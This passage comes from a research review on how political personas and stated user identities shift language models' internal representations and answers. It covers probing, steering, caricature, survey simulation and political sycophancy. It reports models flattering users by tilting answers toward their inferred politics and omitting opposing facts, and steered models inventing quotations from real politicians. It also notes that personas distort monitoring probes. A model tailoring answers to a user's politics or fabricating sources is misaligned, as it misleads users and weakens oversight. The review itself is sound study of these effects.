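Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven other open models, bringing the total to eight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (stored numbers) each. For each pair of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. The 33 axes form 528 pairs, so each model has a profile of 528 differences. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the average correlation between two models' profiles was 0.84. The subtraction cancels out similarities that don't depend on the persona, such as the closeness of "lawyer" and "attorney", which all eight models surely share.

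They also compared the profiles with word embeddings. They trained one set on liberal text and another on conservative text, each with about 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails. The difference between the two sets had an average correlation of 0.64 with the difference between the two personas. A chatbot has learned from both sides' writing, but an instruction to play one side seems to bring out associations like those in that side's text alone. This fits the account in which a model continues a text according to its author's apparent politics.

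The match is substantial, but a correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The liberal and conservative labels apply to whole outlets and podcasts, not individual articles, and the settings for the embeddings were chosen after several had been tried. Both correlations may also owe a good deal to the political axis, which appears in 32 of the 528 pairs and has by far the largest changes. It is unsurprising that a model would learn that partisans think well of their own side.

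The persona's effect was weak in the early layers, emerged by about the middle of the model and grew stronger after that. It was largest at the last token of the prompt. Averaging over all the tokens of the request gave nearly the same pattern of differences, but at about half the size.

### Does the rearrangement affect what the model does?

The steering test in *Persona Perspectives* addresses this directly. The authors asked the model whether it associated a word more with one pole of an axis or the other, say with "good" or "bad". While it answered, they pushed its activations along a different axis, such as soft–hard. If "hard" lies close to "good" in the conservative persona's activations, a push towards "hard" should make that persona more likely to answer "good". They did this for all 1,056 combinations of a pushed axis and a rated axis, with 1,000 words each, and checked how well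 the cosines predicted the side effects:

| Cosines taken from | Correlation with side effects, liberal persona | Correlation with side effects, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own cosines gave the best predictions, which means the rearrangement affects the model's judgements. The opposite persona's cosines also worked fairly well, so the two personas share much of the structure. A more demanding test compares only the differences between the personas. Where two axes were closer together under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, a push along one axis also tended to have a larger side effect on the other under the liberal persona, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 1,056 combinations.

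The rearrangement also affects tools for monitoring models. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality without a persona, and these probes rated the same disputed statements differently under the liberal and conservative personas.

All these experiments assigned the model a persona. If the user had instead written "I am a conservative Republican," the activations might have moved in a similar way, or the model might have represented this as a fact about the user without adopting the user's evaluations.

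### Predicting an author's party

A second line of research starts from texts and politicians whose party or ideology is known. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three older models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. Their best probes used the models' activations to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians left out of the probes' training data, the correlation was about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the voting records were randomly shuffled.

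The same probes, without further training, also ranked 400 news outlets from left to right, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This suggests the models had not simply memorised the ratings of well-known politicians. Steering the models along the probes' directions made their short political essays more liberal or more conservative. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and least reliable on free speech and trust in science.

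Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party from the model's activations. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers but were accurate by layer 14, and the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

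Tam takes the gap between the two figures as a sign that the model encodes far more about party than its answers show, but the figures are on different scales. If the scores for each party follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.945 would mean labelling around 85% of the tweets correctly, so the real gap would be closer to 20 points than to 30. The probe was also trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without a single example. Some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about this collection, such as the phrases each party repeated in those years.

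Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, to break the activations down into narrower features. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had recognisable political content. One was most active on Republican tweets attacking the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another was most active on Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy. For each of these two features, the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party.

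The party direction therefore seems to partly represent topics, which makes it direct evidence that the model associates those topics with parties. This also makes the direction harder to use as a measure of identity. A question about the border may move the activations towards the Republican side because of its subject, regardless of who asks it.

### Steering towards a party

To test the direction's effect, Tam had the model complete 150 prompts, most of them on disputed issues, while pushing its activations towards one party or the other at layer 18. This reversed some of the model's stances. After the words "Medicare for All would", the push to the left produced a promise of fairer and more effective health care, and the push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the model cited the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute on the benefits when pushed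 left and the libertarian Cato Institute on the costs when pushed right.

Steering could also change answers to prompts without an explicit political subject. When asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa if steered to the right. Its advice on cars and home energy was about the same in both directions. The effect apparently depends on whether the training text links a subject to partisan politics, although energy policy has such links too.

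The model also invented quotations. The completion about taxpayers attributed a remark to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, that included a made-up figure for the tax increase. The people named in such completions exist, and their politics usually fit the direction of the push, but Tam could not find a source for the quotations. A reader who recognises the speaker would have little reason to doubt the quotation.

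These examples should be read with some caution, because Tam sorts the completions into recurring types but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts changed sides. Some examples also fit the expected pattern poorly. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. The push to the left produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, against enlarging the Supreme Court, even though that has been a Democratic proposal in recent years. The push towards a party can't explain all the made-up sources either, because the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam had removed the direction. The published examples include no completions from the unmodified model, which would have shown how often it makes up sources anyway.

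### Does the party direction describe the user?

Tam calls partisan bias "a structural property of how these models encode information about their users". The experiments don't support that broad a claim, because they involve no users. The probe predicts the party of whoever wrote a text. A user who writes like a congressional press office may well produce activations on one party's side, but the retired evangelical farmer has written only one sentence of self-description and a short question. Even if the probe scored this as Republican, post-training might have stopped that information from affecting the model's answer. Tam shifted the activations toward a party by hand, which shows how such a shift affects the output but not whether a user's introduction would cause it.

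A proper test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in an identity cue. It would measure the change in the model's activations, check whether it predicts the change in the answer, and then remove the activation change to see whether the answer still shifts. Yan and colleagues did this for hints of race, gender and age in requests for film recommendations. In the strongest case, the changes in activations and answers had a correlation of 0.87, and in some models removing the activation change suppressed the shift in answers. They didn't test political identities, so their result makes Tam's claim more plausible but doesn't establish it.

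Ablating the partisan direction made only some of the model's completions neutral, which suggests that partisanship does not lie along a single direction. After ablation, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical note, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and repealing Obamacare a public health crisis.

Tam offers three explanations for the slant that remains after ablation. The model may have a general left lean spread throughout its weights, partisanship may take up more than one dimension, or later layers may rebuild the signal after its removal. A general left lean can't explain the verdict on Medicare for All, which leans right, so at least one of the other two probably contributes. The remaining slant is part of the model's baseline lean in any case, so a developer who removed the party direction could still have a model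 that gives slanted answers.

### More than one left and right

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right direction mixes distinct kinds of political opinion. They built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for state authority, which their scheme counts as right-wing. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. On questionnaires unlike the training text, separate probes for the four areas stayed accurate, while a single left–right probe did worse.

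A single direction could therefore give a misleading score for a party such as France's National Front, which combined right-wing views on immigration with left-wing economics. It could also give a misleading score for the farmer, whose views on farm subsidies and religion may fall on different sides.

In one steering example, the change inside the model never reached its answer. Researchers asked Mistral 7B about higher taxes on the rich and steered it politically to the right. In the middle layers, the most likely next words became negative, but in the last two layers, the most likely word was the start of a reply that the question is subjective. If post-training has taught a model to decline at this point, a stated identity can change its activations considerably while barely changing its answer.

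The directions also carry over to other languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) derived a liberal–conservative direction for Llama 3.1 8B from English texts and used it to shift the model's answers to a political questionnaire in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model often gave fewer usable answers as a result. In one setting for Turkish, the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies rose from 0.6 to 32.8 on a test of 62 statements, so a good part of the measured shift there is based on the statements that the model still answered. Another limit is that most of the data comes from the US. Kim and colleagues caution that a single left–right line may describe less polarised countries poorly, and Nourji (2026) has since extended the probes to the European Parliament.

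### From open models to frontier systems

Much of this evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B and models of similar size, which are small and old by current standards. Tam studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and Poonia and Jain studied models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kozlowski and colleagues found consistent results across eight models, including one with 70 billion parameters, which is the best sign that the findings extend beyond small models. Hu and colleagues found left and right more clearly separated in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a smaller one of the same family.

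In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, then applied them to political statements under a Democratic and a Republican persona. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the preferred side flipped with the persona. On the much smaller Gemma-3-27B, the probe separated the two sides strongly under the Democratic persona but hardly at all under the Republican one. Activations can therefore follow a partisan persona even in a large model, but the pattern varies between models.

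On Gemma, steering along the probe's direction raised the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The methods that Gilg and colleagues tried had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen model, so a direction that predicts a large model's behaviour may not work for changing it. The researchers suggest that this may be because Qwen uses only some of its parts for each token, or because larger models keep their representations of different personas further apart.

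Current frontier chatbots also differ in that many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most of these studies measured activations at the end of a short prompt, and a persona's effect could grow or fade over the thousands of tokens that follow. Only the companies that run the leading chatbots can measure these chatbots' activations, so independent researchers have to work from the answers.

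## Giving the model a political persona

Someone who tells a chatbot "You are a progressive Democrat" is asking it to play a member of that group. The portrayal is accurate if the answers match what progressive Democrats say, and exaggerated if the answers follow the party line more firmly, or on more subjects, than most Democrats do. The model can also refuse and reply that it has no political views.

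When a one-line persona tells the model only that it is a progressive Democrat, the model fills in the rest from what it associates with that identity. It can then answer a question about nuclear power only as a typical progressive Democrat would.

The typical answer is often a good guess for one question, but few people give the typical answer to every question. Suppose that 70% of a party's supporters back its position on each of ten issues, and that their views on each issue are independent. Only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of supporters would agree with the party on all ten, whereas a model that always chose the most likely answer would do so every time.

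### How far a label moves the answers

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented characters, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had them take the Political Compass Test as each one. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The researchers then repeated the test twice, once with "left leaning libertarian" inserted at the start of every description and once with "right leaning authoritarian".

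Without a label, most of the characters came out left-wing and libertarian in every model. The table shows how far each label moved the average character from its unlabelled position. Positive numbers are shifts towards the economic right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | Left-libertarian label, economic | Left-libertarian label, social | Right-authoritarian label, economic | Right-authoritarian label, social |
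|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | −1.25 | 1.42 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | 4.52 | 3.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.83 | −0.40 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.12 | −1.09 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | 4.67 | 7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | 5.20 | 6.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | 5.55 | 6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes, and it moved the three large models by about 5 to 7 points. The left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect. Much of this difference probably arises because the models already leaned left-libertarian, as in the example with invented word counts for Party A and Party B.

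The starting point can't explain why three of the small models moved to the economic right when the label said "left leaning". One possible reason is that these models gave more weight to the word "libertarian", which in American English usually means a supporter of free markets. The experiment never used the two halves of the label separately, so it can't show whether this is the reason.

Some of the smaller shifts are no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. On a subset of the characters, paraphrasing the prompt moved Mistral's average position by about 1.6 points, while the left-libertarian label moved it by 1.4 points with both axes combined. For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrasing moved the average by 0.7 points and the right-authoritarian label moved it by 8.6, so the large shifts are far too large to be explained by rewording.

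The sizes of these effects also depend on the answer format. The software let the models choose only between "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", and it always took the most likely option. A model therefore could not refuse or stay neutral. Even a slight preference produced a definite answer, as in the word-sorting test by Bai and colleagues.

Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the character descriptions into 15 themes and found that, even without an added label, characters connected with history leaned towards the economic left, while those connected with business leaned right. The characters differed mainly on a few statements, such as one about whether people should be able to buy and sell land. Some of the original descriptions mention politics, including one of a socialist historian, so occupation alone doesn't explain the whole pattern. Still, the pattern suggests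 that a developer who writes "You are a business consultant" to set a chatbot's tone may also be changing its politics.

### "You are" compared with "I am"

A model that treats a persona as an instruction and a user's self-description as information should change its answers more when told "You are a conservative" than when told "I am a conservative". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) expected this result in *GermanPartiesQA*. They used 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, the voting advice application of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, to which the parties had given official answers. ChatGPT-3.5 had to answer each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

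The researchers then introduced the leader of each party's parliamentary group in two ways. One prompt read "I am Friedrich Merz", followed by his party, gender, year of birth and profession. The other read "You are Friedrich Merz", with the same facts and a note that he was a member of parliament. Every answer that matched the party's own scored 1, an opposite answer scored 0, and a neutral answer to a statement on which the party took a side scored 0.5. The average gives the percentage of agreement with the leader's own party:

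| Leader's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| AfD (far right) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| The Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |

On average, agreement with the leader's party rose by 8.9 points with "I am" and by 8.6 with "You are". Batzner and colleagues conclude that there is no notable difference, which is true of the average but not of every leader. With "You are", Merz's persona agreed with his party 4.4 points more often, while the persona of the Left's leader agreed with the Left 3.8 points less often. These differences nearly cancel out, but they are unlikely to be noise because scores varied by only about one point between repeated runs.

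The similar averages show that a user's self-description can change a model's answers as much as an assigned role does, but not that the model was flattering the user. The prompt didn't specify whose opinion it wanted, so after "I am Friedrich Merz" the model may have answered the questionnaire on his behalf. Batzner and colleagues prefer to call the change personalisation, because the test can't distinguish it from sycophancy. A clearer test of political sycophancy would ask for the model's own assessment, or for a fact, and check whether the answer still changed. The prompts also named well-known politicians, whose positions the model may have learned directly. The party-by-party scores come from a single model that is now several generations old.

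The personas were often inaccurate. With either wording, the personas of the SPD's and the Left's leaders agreed most with the Greens. Under "You are", the persona of the AfD's Alice Weidel agreed with the centre-right CDU/CSU on 64% of the statements but with her own party on only 56%, which makes it far more moderate than the real Weidel. The scoring may partly explain this, because Batzner and colleagues recorded refusals and balanced replies as "neutral", which earns half a point with any party that takes a side. If the model avoided speaking for the AfD, this scoring would make the persona look more moderate.

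Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) found in *Greener Than Humans?* that newer models also respond to both wordings. They used 17 statements from a long-running German survey to score environmental attitudes on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs about the environment. They gave three models 11 identities and compared the results with two baselines, one with no role and one with the role of a helpful assistant. Six identities were professional roles, such as chief financial officer or economically liberal politician, which the models received in both wordings. The other five were types of environmental attitude from the survey, given only as "I am" statements.

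The role of an environmental campaigner raised both scores in all three models, and the role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower them. For the size of the shift, Kunkel and colleagues used the distance between two points on a graph of the scales:

shift = √[(change in concern)² + (change in beliefs)²]

Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 shifted more when told to play a professional role ("You are") than when the user claimed the role ("I am"), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted more when the user claimed it. Averaged over the six roles, the shift for Grok 4.1 was 2.03 with "You are" and 1.63 with "I am", compared with 1.28 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 1.68 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

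GPT-5.2's shifts for individual roles were about 70% larger with "You are" than with "I am". Kunkel and colleagues report that the wording mattered least for this model, but they base this on a different measure, the distance between the average position of all "You are" answers and that of all "I am" answers. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in such an average. For example, if "You are" moved the campaigner up by 2 points and the politician down by 2, and "I am" moved each by only 1, the two averages would be identical.

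The study treats the "I am" shifts as sycophancy. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger than in the German party test, because the prompt told the models to judge the statements by the best information available to them. However, several statements are in the first person, such as one about feeling worried for future generations. If a user has just written "I am the CFO of a large corporation", a model could reasonably take "me" in such a statement to mean the CFO.

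The five attitude types are closer to stated opinions than to identities. One includes the view that fear of climate change is exaggerated, which nearly answers the questionnaire item on whether people exaggerate its consequences. Even so, the models' answers were about 2 points away from the real group's average, roughly as far as the professional roles had moved them from the baseline. A model can therefore be easy to steer but poor at imitating the people it has to represent. In a deployed chatbot, the system prompt may also assign one identity while the user states another, and their effects can interact.

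### Caricature

The main objection to personas is that they produce caricatures. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as an answer that is recognisable as the persona's and exaggerates the persona's distinctive traits at the expense of the topic. An example is a nonbinary persona answering a question about computers by talking about LGBTQ activism.

To measure the exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write three kinds of text: answers by the persona on the topic, answers on the topic by an unspecified "person", and texts by the persona on no particular topic. They built a semantic axis from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and rescaled each answer's similarity to it:

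exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average similarity of the persona's answers on the topic, s_topic is the average similarity of an unspecified person's answers on the topic, and s_persona is the average similarity of the persona's texts without a topic. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means it writes as it does without a topic.

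Among 15 personas in simulated online forums, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones scored highest for caricature. Broad topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. Liberal and conservative personas scored higher on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, and this gap was wider for them than for any other persona. A conservative persona apparently brings up conservatism even when the subject is health in general. These results came from an early version of GPT-4. The method compares the model's answers only with its other answers, so it can show that identity dominates an answer but not whether real conservatives write differently.

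Comparisons with real people support the objection, and they include recent models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compared the two sets of answers. One of the surveys covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 in the table means that the simulated public matched the human one:

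| Compared with real respondents | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

In this pattern, an invented party supporter gives the typical answer ten times in a row. GPT-6.1-Sol shows it most strongly, but it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other two models answered each question separately. Answering them together could make its answers more consistent with one another. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that stronger models caricature more, although it gives no sign that the problem has gone away.

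Researchers can add to the exaggeration when they turn survey data into a persona. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from respondents to a large US election survey, then removed political statements step by step. The full description included the line "You are a strong Democrat", a past vote, and lists of people and groups that the persona loved or hated. To make the lists, the researchers took ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and converted 90 or more to love and 10 or less to hate.

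In the main test, with GPT-4o-mini, the full personas overstated the gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other party by 15 points. Without the love and hate lists, the gap matched the survey, but the personas still almost uniformly attributed good qualities to their own side and bad ones to the other. That changed only when the researchers also removed the party label, but the gap in feelings then fell below the human value, so no version was right on every measure.

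Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be salience. Survey respondents are asked for opinions even on subjects they don't care about, and the persona turns each of their answers into an instruction that is always active. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. They also imply that a chatbot developer can make a persona less realistic by giving it a longer political description.

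### What a group thinks or what others write about it

A model given a persona may also answer as outsiders imagine the group would. Text seldom states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. Members of each group answered questions about life in America and about politics, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The study then measured whether four language models, when playing a member of the group, gave answers closer to those of members or those of outsiders.

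When the models answered as a person with impaired vision about what life is like for that group, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitation in 18 of 24 comparisons, which covered four models and six measures of similarity. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for a nonbinary person and 23 of 24 for a white person. The effect was weaker on political questions but still present for several groups, including women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27 of 48). When GPT-4 gave a blind person's view of immigration, it focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border, which a blind voter is unlikely to consider most relevant.

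Replacing the words "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a typical name for a member of that group often brought the model's answers closer to those of group members, though there were exceptions. A likely reason is that names appear beside text written by the people named, while group labels more often appear in text about the group.

Partisan labels may work differently, and Wang and colleagues didn't test them as identities. Democrats and Republicans write a lot as members of their parties, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that the word associations of partisan personas resemble those in each side's own text. This suggests that a persona for a major American party draws substantially on what its members write. But their opponents also write about them at length, and a model may learn about a small party, or a group with little published writing, mostly from other people's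 descriptions. How much a persona reflects a group's own writing rather than outsiders' descriptions probably varies by group.

The answers were also less varied than human ones. In 100 responses per question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions the researchers sorted answers into. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that rewards likely text. That can't be the full explanation, because a model does best on this objective when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. Post-training that favours one kind of answer is another plausible cause. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its opinions were as varied as people's.

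### The reply from survey simulation

Researchers who use personas to simulate surveys have a partial answer to these objections. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) helped to popularise the method, and described each simulated respondent by a set of traits instead of a single label. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) showed the method's limits. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter et al., 2026) summarises the criticism: the models' default opinions didn't match the population's, demographic prompts gave too little control, and political leanings varied unpredictably between topics. Later work has therefore tried to add what a short description leaves out.

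Bang and colleagues tried to make Qwen's personas more varied by using higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes. These methods reduced the excessive correlations, but mainly because the personas answered more randomly. When asked the same question twice, these personas switched sides of the scale in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people questioned ten days apart.

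Bang and colleagues instead gave every persona stable differences from its party. For example, a strong Democrat might value tradition, rarely follow politics, and have somewhat more conservative views on climate than most people with similar politics. These personas changed sides in 7% of cases on Qwen. At equal consistency, their answers also had more realistic correlations than those of any other method, on both open models and all three surveys. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the results were mixed, and in one setting a plain reminder that real people hold mixed views worked better.

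The method draws the differences at random and adjusts the answers to match the known totals of a real survey. This can make a simulated public look more like a real one, but it adds no information about what any particular Democrat thinks.

Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 6 German parties, 18 Swiss candidates and 21 American survey respondents, instead of using a persona prompt. Each model learned to write a short chain of reasoning before its answer, and was rewarded when the answer matched the one the person or party had given. On questions not used in training, the models built on the largest of three base models scored 71% for the Swiss candidates (random guessing gets 50%), 53% for the German parties and 45% for the American respondents (random guessing gets 33% for both). Training on reasoning raised scores by 1 to 6 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

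These models learn from a person's own answers, so they depend less on what a group label suggests. They still made a systematic error, because the simulated Swiss candidates were on average more centrist and more conservative than the real ones. Party labels tend to produce the opposite error, exaggeration. The American scores also show that much about a voter remains unknown even after 67 answered questions, and a chatbot with a one-line persona has none of those answers.

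## Telling the model who is asking

In the German party test, describing the user to a model changed its answers about as much as assigning it a role did. For a user's identity alone to have this effect, the model has to infer what people with that identity usually think about the question and shift its answer towards that view. When the user states an opinion, the model doesn't have to infer one.

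A simple formula separates the inference from the shift:

identity shift = w × (inferred view − baseline answer)

Suppose views on crime run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), the model's baseline answer is −2, and it infers that the typical view of retired evangelical farmers is +6. The weight w is the share of the distance between the baseline and the inferred view that the model's answer moves. If w is 0.5, the answer shifts 0.5 × (6 − (−2)) = 4 points to the right. If the user states an opinion, that opinion replaces the inferred view, and w may be different. If the answer doesn't change when a user claims to belong to a group, w may be zero, or the model may not associate the group with any particular view.

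Perez and colleagues found early evidence of this kind of accommodation in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, describe the earlier paper's political test, which combined quiz questions on 17 topics with 58 user identities. Each prompt gave the user's identity and position before asking for the model's view. Models tended to give the answer the user would prefer, and there was evidence that post-training on human ratings could make this worse. But because the prompts stated a position as well as an identity, a model could agree with the user without inferring anything from the identity.

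### Crossing identity with opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two causes separately. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and turn each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality standards brought a 22% increase in new renewable-energy investments and raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. They then asked thirteen models to give an opinion on every item in at most 200 words.

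Fu and colleagues described the user's identity with a short profile of one of nine voter types from the Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology, which range from the Progressive Left to the Faith and Flag Conservatives. They expressed the user's opinion as a first-person argument for the left or the right side of the dilemma. Every model answered with neither signal, with identity only, with opinion only and with both, giving 13,500 answers per model.

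Three language models then scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). They received the dilemma, the news item and the answer, but not the user's identity or opinion. Fu and colleagues averaged the three scores and subtracted the baseline score to get the shift.

All 13 models shifted significantly when told only the user's identity, and the shifts closely followed the left-to-right order of the voter types. The gap between a model's furthest shifts to the left and to the right was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2.

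When users stated only an opinion, the ranking was nearly reversed. Llama 3.3 70B had the widest gap, at 10.3 points, and Mistral Small 3.2 had a gap of 8.3. Kimi K2.5's gap was −5.2, because it leaned left when the user argued for the right, and vice versa. Across the 13 models, the correlation (rho) between the two rankings was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With so few models, the plausible range is wide, from about −0.9 to −0.4. A test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi K2.5 as hard to sway, although identity moved it more than it moved almost any other model.

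Some of this contrast may come from where the signals appeared. The identity was in the system prompt and the opinion was in the user's message, so a model that gives more weight to system prompts would seem more influenced by identity. To check this, Fu and colleagues moved the identity to the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion to the system prompt for Llama 3.3 70B. Both signals still had significant effects on a sample of 30 items. But they tested each model only with the signal it was already susceptible to, so the check doesn't show that the ranking of all 13 models would stay the same if the positions were swapped.

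The opinions also included arguments based on the evidence in the news item, and often ended by pressing the model to agree, for instance by asking whether a drop in reoffending isn't exactly what a policy should aim for. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34.2% of 38 topics when the user asked directly and on 94.7% when the user argued. Some of what Fu and colleagues count as agreement with an opinion may therefore be a response to the argument for it.

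A more conservative identity didn't always produce a more conservative answer. Six of the 13 models shifted less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the type furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read these models' answers and found that they had become more detached, analysing the group from outside. A model can evidently identify a group's views without adopting its perspective.

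### When identity and opinion come together

When the user gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Its average size was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

The formula suggests one reason, which is that identity and opinion are both evidence of the user's view. If the model's estimate of the farmer's view is already +6, and the farmer then argues for a position at +6, the argument doesn't change the estimate. The ends of the scale also limit how far an answer can move.

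Part of the shortfall comes from how the averages are calculated. They ignore direction, so a shift of +4 from identity and one of −3 from opinion add up to 7 points, although together they would nearly cancel out. Cancellation can't explain the shortfall when identity and opinion shifted answers in the same direction, where the combined shift averaged 5.4 to 6.4 points and was still smaller than the sum. But random variation inflates the average size of any shift, and adding two averages counts that variation twice.

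In some cases, the stated identity seemed to outweigh a contrary opinion. When a Committed Conservative argued for the left, Kimi K2.5 shifted 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B shifted 6.8. The result for Kimi K2.5 is hard to interpret because this model tended to move against the user's opinion even when the user stated no identity. The left-wing argument and the conservative label may both have pushed it to the right.

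The opinions meant to contradict a voter type's usual view may not always have done so, either. For the condition with both signals, GPT-4.1 wrote each argument in the voice of the voter type. In a published example, a member of the Outsider Left was supposed to argue the right-wing case on family leave. The text mentions the 48% of parents who reached an arrangement with their employer, but it ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If many texts returned to the type's usual view like this, identity would appear to outweigh opinion in cases where the two barely conflicted. The human check of these texts gives figures for invented facts and for fit with the voter type, but not for whether the texts argued the assigned side.

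### Slant that the user can't easily see

The judges also marked answers that treated one side as the only defensible one, and answers that left out one side's facts. The first two rows of the table give the rates across all 13 models. The other two are averages over the five policy areas for the models with the clearest contrast:

| Share of answers marked | No signal | Identity only | Opinion only | Both |
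|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided structure, all models | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Omitted facts, all models | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| One-sided structure, Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 37% | 74% |
| One-sided structure, Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 17% | 63% | 45% |

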